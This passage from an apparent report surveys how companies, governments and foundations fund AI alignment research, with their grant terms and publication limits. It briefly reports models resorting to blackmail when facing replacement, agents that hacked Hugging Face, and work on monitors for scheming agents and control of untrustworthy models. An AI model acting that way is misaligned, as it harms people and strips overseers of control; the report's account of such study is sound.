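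The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* sets out the fund's original terms. The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, ran the fund and invited the first recipients to apply. The recipients worked on ways to evaluate frontier models, and the fund paid only for research on versions already in public use. That rule excluded pure theory and any study of models before release.

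A second round followed in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5m, an average of over $450,000 each. Judging by the titles, most of the projects concern biological or cyber misuse. But two are about networks of interacting AI systems, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers by the companies. Apollo Research, a non-profit when the fund began, won a grant to build monitors that catch scheming agents from their outward behaviour alone.

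The AI Safety Fund now seems to be winding down. Meridian, its independent administrator, announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over the fund's management. Earlier that year, the Forum's web page for the fund invited researchers to register for future rounds. The Forum has since removed the invitation and plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

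Individual companies' fellowships have become more important. Anthropic has supported more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months. According to a University of Chicago listing, fellows receive $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates a fellow costs around $125,000, and 200 fellows would have cost about $25m, more than twice the AI Safety Fund. This estimate excludes benefits and mentors' time, and earlier cohorts may have had different terms.

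In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a smaller pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. An outside fellowship can't easily replace such teams. Waters's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that fellows typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would affect its decisions. The company has separately promised $7.5m to Britain's Alignment Project.

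Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers credits for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, but no stipend. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Google DeepMind may run a larger program. The Future of Life Institute lists a DeepMind fund that distributes $5m to $15m a year, but takes the figure from a third-party website.

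| Programme | Support | Main topics invited | Models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round (Frontier Model Forum) | Grants, over $5m in total | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, synthetic content | Deployed models, under the fund's 2024 rule |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing, mentor | Safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse | API credits; no access to internal systems |
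| Anthropic Fellows Program | Stipend, computing, mentor | Scalable oversight, robustness and control, model organisms, interpretability, security, model welfare | Mainly open-weight models and public APIs |
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Safer open-weight models, hazardous training data, side effects of fine-tuning, reward hacking, worst-case risk | Open-weight models through Tinker |

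Each company's list of topics resembles its own business or research. Thinking Machines had just released open-weight models, and much of its call concerns whether a developer can release such models safely and what happens when someone fine-tunes them. Anthropic asks for projects that fit its research priorities. Neither company, nor OpenAI, lists harm that arises when systems with different owners interact as a main topic. Some of the resemblance is harmless, since a company can only offer help with the tools and expertise it has.

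Thinking Machines Lab ran two grant programmes in the same year, which makes it a more telling comparison. *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* offered $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits for work on models that communicate with people in real time, which the company is also developing. The other programme offered safety researchers less than half as much in credits and no money.

### Publication and what recipients do next

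Thinking Machines Lab's safety research grants consist of credits for its service. The company encourages recipients to publish and claims no ownership of their work, but its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require them to get written approval before publishing anything that uses its services or materials, or that mentions the company. That covers nearly everything the grants support. The terms set no deadline for a decision and no limit on the grounds for refusal. Recipients even need approval to acknowledge the grant, although many journals require authors to disclose their funding. The company may never refuse anyone, but researchers can't know in advance whether it will let them publish findings that embarrass it. A university can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides these terms.

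Deeper access to models has also come with conditions on publication. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had early access to GPT-4 and Claude under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Its later agreements were better but still gave companies some control over what it published. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's test of whether an attacker could make an open-weight model dangerous by fine-tuning it. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and the agreement required METR to submit its post for approval.

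For a report on GPT-5, METR removed some details of a safety checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. According to METR's Sato, the removals didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning, but kept the right to approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR can therefore answer questions that researchers without this access can't, but readers have to trust its account of what was left out.

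The best evidence on what happens to recipients comes from Anthropic's programme. The company reports that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship and that over 35 percent of those in past cohorts later joined it full-time. If the hiring rate holds for all 200 fellows, that is about 70 people. For many fellows the four-month programme is in effect a job interview, which gives them a strong reason to choose a project their mentor cares about. Anthropic also says it has helped many more fellows find full-time safety work elsewhere. OpenAI's first fellows have not finished yet.

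### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Most outside researchers' only agreement with the company whose model they test is the terms of service that every user accepts. In 2024 these terms generally prohibited jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to produce various kinds of harmful content. But a researcher testing how easily a chatbot gives out instructions for a weapon has to try to get them. The company could then close the researcher's account or, in the United States, sue under computer misuse and copyright laws. Seed companies have similarly used licences to restrict research.

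Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Longpre and colleagues also thought the risk of suspension changed what people studied, since researchers might test milder attacks, or study text rather than images or the use of software tools. Much of the research used Meta's Llama 2, which people could download and test without an account, or OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

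These observations came from informal conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with such research. They can't show how large the effect was, and they probably understate it, because the conversations left out anyone the terms had scared off entirely.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules. Researchers must protect users' data, report flaws promptly and keep those flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually up to 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to penalise these researchers' accounts and to offer an appeal if it suspends one by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance. The draft commitments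 directly address agenda capture by including a promise not to limit research because it may be against the company's interests.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which the researcher must be able to justify afterwards. This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the conduct, but less well for suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting weapon instructions has to decide at once. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but someone would again have to decide who qualifies.

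OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code for the most advanced models goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow its rules. They also agree not to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Thinking Machines sets no limit on how long researchers may have to wait for its approval.

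In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations find security flaws, launched a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still calling for legal and technical safe harbours, and pointed out that companies could offer most of the protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

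### Whether the programmes widen the field or steer it

Supporters of company programmes can point to people who would otherwise have done no alignment research. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and has taken physicists and mathematicians. Its mentors propose ideas, but the fellows choose among them and shape the project. Thinking Machines calls its list of topics "non-exhaustive on purpose".

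Some results are also awkward for the sponsors. Anthropic fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Other work has directly helped the sponsor. One fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks became a key part of Anthropic's safeguards.

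Data on unsuccessful applicants would show more clearly than a list of published papers whether the programmes mainly widen the field or steer it. If they mainly widen it, most people who narrowly miss a place should end up outside alignment research. If they mainly steer it, those people should still be doing alignment research, but on different topics from the fellows. The comparison would be fairly convincing if programmes chose by lottery among applicants of similar quality. Comparing the projects people proposed with the ones they finished would also help.

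A public list of projects at the start of each cohort would be enough to show which ones were never published. Some fellows who haven't published may have unfinished work or a failed experiment, and outsiders currently can't tell these cases apart from results that someone preferred not to release. The companies already hold most of these records, and a government or foundation that shares the cost of a programme could insist on their release.

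## Government programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States

A government can share the cost of alignment research with companies and still choose the projects itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made the largest attempt so far with the Alignment Project, which has awarded about £27m to 60 projects. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but several of its grants went to topics on which companies have published little. A weakness of public funding is that ministers and officials can change their priorities within months, as they have in both Britain and the United States since early 2025.

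### How the Alignment Project chooses

UK AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15m, or about $20m, which was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12m of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. (That is a far narrower count than the funder's own total for the year. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

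The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in 13 of those submitted. The average grant was around £450,000.

The large number of applications suggests that a lack of money was holding the field back, though it shows only that many people wanted grants. The institute had invited people who had never considered alignment to apply, and the winners include economists and physicists. Grants to newcomers are less likely to cause crowding out than grants to people already in the field.

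UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the stages of review. Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words. Members of the institute's research staff, called research sponsors, judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to improve their proposals with a sponsor's help. A panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

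The institute's staff had most influence before anyone applied, because they wrote the list of research priorities. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, they say they deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates. The list runs roughly from the most theoretical topics to the most empirical. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* acknowledges that some topics get more detail largely because the staff or their collaborators had worked on them. Two of the project's seven advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised the project specifically for seeking provable guarantees. Applicants presumably wrote their proposals with these preferences in mind.

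Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argues that companies' safety work covers "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Research that needs full access to a frontier model is easiest to do inside a company, and people who work there come to see it as the most important research. Irving also blames company culture and some groupthink, and admits to having shared this view while at DeepMind. This insider testimony is useful, but Irving has an interest in the conclusion, having left the institute to found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to do the theoretical work it believes companies neglect.

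### What the grants pay for

The funders and the researchers' universities have published descriptions of at least nine projects. The table lists each under the closest of the 11 categories that Delaney and colleagues used for company papers, though some of the matches are debatable.

| Project | Led by | Nearest category | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Multi-agent safety | 0 |
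| Economic design of rules and information for AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Control, partly multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Safety by design | 2 |
| Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Bei Jiang, Alberta | Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Data needed to learn honest human preferences | John Duchi, Stanford | Human feedback | 31 |
| Corrective training for models that resist it | Linglong Kong, Alberta | Human feedback, loosely | 31 |
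| A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | None | – |
| More predictable training algorithms | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | None | – |
| Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | None | – |

Jin's project directly addresses the gap in company research. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Part of their project concerns memory, because developers can make an AI system forget. For example, an overseer might test the same agent many times without it learning from the earlier tests.

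LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. One part of it proposes hypotheses, and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. A company with a successful chatbot has little commercial reason to start again with a different design.

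Jiang's project would also be useful to companies. A developer whose model has millions of conversations a day would regularly see dangerous failures that occur once in a million conversations, but 100,000 independent test conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of showing none. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, explains that statisticians already have tools for rare events but that language-model testers seldom use them.

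The last three rows fit none of the categories, because Delaney and colleagues devised the categories for company research. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Van Roy aims to develop a general model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. Work like this is unlikely to lead to a product soon, so Nelson and Arrow would have expected companies to leave it to others.

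None of the nine is mainly about interpretability, one of the companies' favourite topics. This fits the idea that a public fund will choose different problems from companies, but the pattern may not hold across the rest of the portfolio. The nine aren't a random sample. UK AISI picked three to show the portfolio's range, and the other six come from announcements by one Canadian funder and one university department.

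### Company money in a public fund

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12m added after the launch. The public announcements don't include comparable figures for Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft, so the government's share of the funding is hard to work out.

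OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the gift partly by conceding that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. It argues that the field needs ideas "that may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", including work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI also promises that its money does not influence the existing selection process. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed the proposals. The money let the institute fund more of them, perhaps a dozen at the average grant size.

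The general rules are looser and let each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. The application guidance does not specify how much weight those scores carry. A founding partner such as Anthropic could therefore have marked down a proposal it disliked, though there is no public sign that any company did. The institute could settle this by publishing which funders scored proposals and whether their scores changed any decisions.

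Conflicts of interest can also arise through the advisers. Bengio sits on the advisory board, and LawZero won a grant. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the fund's direction but the selection board picks the winners, so neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI promises to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but gives no details. In a field this small, the people best qualified to advise a fund will often be connected to its applicants or donors.

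The fund decides on publication limits case by case. Ordinary grants mostly follow standard reporting rules, while companies that receive venture capital through the project may face limits on releasing commercially sensitive results. Researchers own their inventions but must give the project a free worldwide licence to use them. These terms probably protect researchers' independence better than the approval rule in Thinking Machines Lab's grants.

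Other terms fit poorly with the usual argument that governments can fund slow research. The institute recommended that projects it paid for directly last only four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report progress against milestones. A grant can support a doctoral student working on a funded project, but isn't meant to cover a whole doctorate. These terms may suit an established professor who already has a team, but they would not let a young researcher spend five years on a theory that might fail.

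Future funding is also uncertain. When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The institute had told rejected applicants they could revise their proposals for a later round.

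### A bet on mathematical guarantees

ARIA, the British funder of high-risk research, backs fewer ideas than the Alignment Project and spends more on each. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do useful work in dangerous settings under mathematical guarantees.

Suppose an AI system has to balance supply and demand on a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including the parts they are unsure about, and a specification, for example that the chance of a blackout must stay below some limit. The AI system designs a controller and must supply a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but a small, trusted program can check it. Only a controller that passes the check goes into use, which is why the original plan called this a gatekeeper.

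RLHF relies on people being able to recognise good work. A proof does not, but it covers only what the engineers wrote down. If nobody included a cyberattack in the model of the grid, the proof offers no protection against one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann accepts that people would need to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully, and part of the programme is meant to help them do so.

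ARIA dropped much of the original plan within two years. It had set aside £18m for machine-learning teams to train specialised AI systems to produce the models and proofs, but cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how programme director David Dalrymple told colleagues that they would probably choose nobody, because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, the chief executive agreed. ARIA redirected the £18m to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

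The decision shows one sensible way to avoid crowding out. ARIA is meant to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and companies were about to provide the AI capabilities at no cost to ARIA. The tools were a better use of public money because anyone can copy them and no company can charge rivals for them. The decision was hard on the applicants, who had presumably put weeks into their bids.

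The second change was less about economics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not be made openly available, an assumption that progress in frontier AI proved wrong. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned first to cybersecurity. The programme ends in 2027.

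Some parts of the revised programme are closer to alignment research than others. A firewall proven correct protects a water system from both human attackers and misaligned AI systems, but it does not change an AI system's goals. Tools that help a few people supervise thousands of AI agents are closer to scalable oversight. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists many teams, mostly at universities, working on the underlying mathematics.

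AI companies may be among the main beneficiaries of this public research. Dalrymple hopes they will use the free tools to train better models, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. That could make models more capable as well as more reliable.

### Canada and Australia

Canada supports the Alignment Project through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which committed C$1m, about 2 percent of the fund. The four Canadian projects in the table each get C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. All four are mathematical or statistical. CIFAR's wider AI safety programme also covers fake evidence in courts and inequality between languages, topics from which companies have less to gain than from making a chatbot follow instructions.

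The Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition in February 2026. The announcements do not give the size of its contribution.

### Federal programmes in the United States

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science outside medicine, started the first federal grant programme close to alignment. The $20m programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, supported research on showing with high confidence that systems based on machine learning would behave safely. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost, so the programme depended on a philanthropic funder's interest. NSF took applications in 2023 and early 2024. Academics reviewed the proposals through the foundation's normal process, a check that the philanthropic money would not have had as a private grant.

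The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on several alignment topics (interpretability, control and resistance to attack), led by the military research agency DARPA together with NSF and the Commerce Department's AI centre. The plan's reason was that developers don't fully understand how frontier models work, and unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

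The administration's action plan endorsed interpretability research and wanted NSF to be one of the agencies paying for it, but the plan itself provided no money. For the 2026 financial year, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget from about $9bn to $3.9bn, which would have left much less for university research of every kind. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75bn. Neither figure shows how much would reach alignment researchers, because NSF funds their work through broader computer science programmes.

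In June 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) points out that the agencies doing such work are small and have to rely on outside experts. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but making the next model safer requires different research.

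### New names and new priorities

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (editor's note to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*). Three days earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

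The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and looking for hidden flaws in foreign systems. It later published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before the renaming, the institute's parent agency had already removed AI safety and fairness from the topics it asked outside partners to work on, and added reducing "ideological bias".

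Britain's grants reflect the change of topics. The institute's first scheme, announced in 2024 under the old name, funded 20 projects on how AI affects wider systems such as financial markets and healthcare. The Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, opened three weeks after the renaming. It offered up to £200,000 a project and listed cyberattacks and misuse among the topics it would fund.

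Alignment research did well under the new name, with the Alignment Project following only five months later. The project's two main research questions are how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A model that escapes control is much easier to describe as a security threat than a biased hiring tool is, which may be why alignment work continued while work on bias was dropped.

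The institute also studies subjects other than weapons and hacking. In October 2026, UK AISI's home page featured research on AI persuasion alongside a study of cyber capabilities. Companies and universities had both published very little on persuasion in Strauss and colleagues' sample. The institute was also hiring for its alignment team that month, according to *Current openings at AI Security Institute*. The renaming seems to have ruled out some topics without ending the institute's interest in how people use AI.

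Ministers can apply stronger pressure than renaming an institute. In 2025 the British government told the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science, to make defence its main priority. The BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* reported that the institute's funding was at stake and that its head had resigned. A foundation could put the same pressure on a grantee, but the grantee could apply to other foundations, while a national institute usually has only one government to ask.

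Ministers explain their funding of alignment research mostly as a way to get people to use AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and says that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The announcement also warns that powerful models could become hard to control. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talks about shared values and long-term economic resilience. Trust and adoption are weak reasons for public funding, because the companies selling AI would gain most from greater trust and could pay for the research themselves. Ministers rarely mention Nelson and Arrow's stronger argument that companies underinvest in research when they can't capture all of its benefits.

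By mid-2026, Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, thought political support for the British institute had weakened. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, partly to poll the public and make the case for keeping the country's AI safety institutions. In October, however, the government promised the institute another £120m, twice its planned annual budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to cyber risks, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The money is for testing, research and technical standards, and the government has not said how much will go to alignment.

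The same package included £100m for a new laboratory that will use AI to protect against biological threats. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI will give the laboratory £100m in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100m in credits, model access and technical help. At face value, OpenAI's contribution is about 18 times what it gave the Alignment Project. Credits cost a company less than their list price and get government scientists used to working with its models.

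## Philanthropy whose money comes from AI

Foundations can pay for alignment research without persuading voters or earning a return, so they can back theories that might take decades to prove useful. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, calls this freedom an underused advantage.

Philanthropy is not independent of the AI industry, because a growing share of its money comes, or soon will, from stock in AI companies. The people who give this money away answer to almost nobody. The political theorist Rob Reich debated this with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich regards large-scale giving as an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. American taxpayers also bear part of the cost, since donors pay no capital gains tax on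 stock they give away after it has risen in value.

Berger sees a large gift as much like a small one, a private person's attempt to improve the world, and thinks Reich demands too much public justification for it. He also argues that governments and markets neglect people who have neither votes nor money. A similar argument applies to alignment, because an AI accident could harm people in countries that have no frontier developer and no say over the countries that have one.

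### How Coefficient Giving decides

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, posts online as lukeprog. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) lists three ways Coefficient's grants come about. Staff assess proposals from researchers, often sent in response to a call on particular topics. They also renew and enlarge grants to past recipients. In other cases, they identify a gap in the field, look for a founder and help start an organisation to fill it.

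The largest recent call for alignment research came out under Coefficient's former name, in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). To go with it, Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 research directions with about a hundred example projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped to raise technical safety grants from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. (These figures leave out security and most fieldbuilding, so they are well below the totals given earlier.)

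When a funder calls for proposals on set topics, researchers still invent the projects, but when its staff look for founders themselves, they choose the problem and often the person too. Coefficient Giving has moved towards this second method because its staff expect transformative AI sooner than they used to and haven't received good applications on some problems they consider critical. It paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free up staff, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), which draws on two and a half years in the job. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), a search for founders.

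Even an ordinary application can change a lot before approval. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one line of work and shrink another, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Much therefore depends on what the staff know. Max Nadeau, a Coefficient grantmaker who posts as maxnadeau, writes in *That seems like a very nonstandard use of the term “Constellation”* that the funder would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory if his colleague Jake Mendel hadn't joined. Mendel knew those areas better, so he could attract stronger proposals and defend unusual ones.

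Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. lukeprog expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m. By comparison, Britain's whole Alignment Project came to about $35m and had several stages of review. Two people can back a strange idea that a committee would have rejected, but they are also more likely to share a blind spot. Berger warns in his letter of a related trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors.

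The writer Scott Alexander, replying to lukeprog, questioned whether good grants need so much staff time. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two, and moves millions of dollars on the common-sense judgement that an organisation looks good and needs money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop. lukeprog answered that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders, which take far longer than responding to applications. That is a fair answer about workload, but it also confirms that Coefficient now means to set much of the agenda itself.

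### What Coefficient chose in 2026

Four of its 2026 grants add up to about $308m.

| Recipient | Grant | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m, including $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs | Alignment theory and rigorous experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Keeping untrustworthy models under control |
| Epoch AI | $68m for three years | Public data on AI capabilities and trends |
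| An institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10m to begin with | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Resolution's grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety, and slightly more than all the technical safety grants Coefficient made in 2025 combined. Resolution wants to use AI models to speed up theoretical work on alignment. It argues that frontier models can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is correct than experiments designed to raise a score on some measure. For example, researchers can check whether a proof is valid. Resolution also plans small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs.

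A company would have trouble justifying this research to its shareholders. Resolution says it may find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, a result that would be valuable to the public but of little use to a firm trying to sell its next model. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Tsimerman's took 12 days.

Redwood's work on control also began outside the companies, when Delaney and colleagues could find no company papers mainly on that topic. The UK AI Security Institute has since taken it up, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Reich thinks philanthropy is at its best when it pays for long experiments and then asks the public to adopt the ones that succeed. Control research is a reasonable example of this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood's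 chief scientist helped investigate.

Epoch does not do alignment research, so its $68m affects the direction of the field only indirectly, by giving other people better evidence about how fast AI is improving. About 70 percent of the other $240m goes to Resolution and the mathematicians, a big push towards theory in a single year when Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams were both concentrating on nearer-term tools. None of the four recipients works mainly on harm from interactions between AI systems with different owners, so philanthropists do not automatically fill every gap that companies leave, even though they don't need to make a profit. However, Coefficient may well fund that topic through smaller grants, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities.

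The grants also concentrate researchers in a few large organisations. Most of the grants above $20m that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks were made in 2026. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and non-profits usually pay, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies offer. The field gains if Resolution attracts people who would otherwise have joined a company or never worked on alignment, but if it hires mostly from universities and government, the money partly moves the same researchers around. Irving came from the British institute, and Berger says philanthropy should pay for this kind of expertise partly because government institutes struggle to keep staff.

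### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy values the foundation at $130bn and calls it the nation's largest non-profit. It has committed $25bn to health research and "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI, but Newsday noted that it hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that its first $40.5m under the new name went to 208 community organisations. The foundation plans to spend at least $1bn over a year across all its programmes.

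OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, sets out four areas for the resilience programme:

- preventing engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems
- the safety of AI models themselves
- the effects of AI on young people

The foundation was then finalising more than $130m in grants. Funding for the third area covers alignment, independent testing of models, and public systems for verifying that companies deploy them safely. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle".

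The split of the $130m among the four areas has not been published. If each area got an equal share, and half of the model safety money went to alignment, alignment would receive about $16m, a tenth of what Coefficient gave Resolution. The real figure could easily be three times that, or close to zero.

There are good reasons to fund the other areas. A small hospital can't afford the cyberdefences that a bank can, and nobody makes much money from preparing for a pandemic that may never come. These areas are also convenient for OpenAI, because better air filters and patched hospital software make the world safer without requiring the company to change how it builds its models. Alignment research, by contrast, can turn up reasons to delay a release. However, Zaremba also asks for independent institutions to evaluate models, and those could embarrass OpenAI. The list of grants, once published,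 will be better evidence of the foundation's priorities than the plan is.

The foundation also has a financial stake in what the research finds. Research that damaged confidence in OpenAI would reduce the value of the foundation's shares, and so the amount it could give to any cause, including curing disease. According to the Chronicle, the foundation's governance ties to the company have alarmed non-profit leaders and watchdogs. More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants the charitable assets kept for public purposes.

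At $1bn a year, the OpenAI Foundation would spend less than 1 percent of $130bn. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, which here would be $6.5bn. The foundation is technically a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it, although Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation.

### Giving that rises and falls with AI valuations

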